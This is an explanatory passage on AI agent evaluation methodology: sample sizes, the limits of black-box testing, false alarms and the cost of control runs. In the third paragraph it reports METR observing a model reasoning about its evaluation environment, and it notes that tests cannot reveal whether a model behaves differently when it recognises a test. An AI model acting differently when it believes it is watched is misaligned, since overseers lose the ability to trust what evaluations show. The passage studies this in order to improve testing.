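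Estimating an agent's success rate to within ε in each of *m* unrelated settings takes at least on the order of *m*/ε² runs, because results from one setting can't be used to estimate success in another. If the settings overlap enough for one common set of tasks to represent them all, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of *m*.

Certifying that an agent always follows a rule is much harder. An agent that adds correctly on every tested problem could still fail on untested ones. For a broad class of programs, Wu and his co-authors show that if errors affect *M* of 2^*n* possible inputs, no method that relies only on asking questions and checking answers can reliably detect them with far fewer than 2^*n*/*M* questions. With 1,000 errors among a million inputs, a tester who picks inputs at random must try about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding an error. The only way around this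 limit is to know something about how the agent works that connects its untested answers to its tested ones.

These results also depend on the agent behaving the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. That may not be true of current models, since METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A null script and a human administrator can't show whether a model acts differently when it recognises a test.

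The checks require extra runs and can produce false alarms. When nothing is wrong, seven independent checks at the 5% level will still raise at least one alarm 30% of the time, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the check before discarding the data. In the file task, adding a null agent, a positive control, a sham, a swapped order and a duplicate arm increases the number of runs from 40 to 240. On AISI's network range, bringing the bound on a weak model's success rate down to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs at 100 million tokens each, or up to 300 billion tokens. Testers there will have to rely on shorter tasks, records of intermediate steps and arguments about the structure of the task.

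Null scripts are a good place to start because they need no language model, and hundreds of runs may take almost no compute. Beyond that, extra null runs help less, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the tested agent. Even if the null success rate were known to be exactly 5%, the interval around the agent's 50-point lead would narrow only from 33–67 to 35–65 points.

Positive controls take more work, but a tester who plans to report that an ability is absent needs one. Postponing any model's control runs is also risky. The company hosting Llama-3.3-70B withdrew it partway through the browser study, before the researcher could test a fix for the logout problem, and the other two models never had that problem on the login task.
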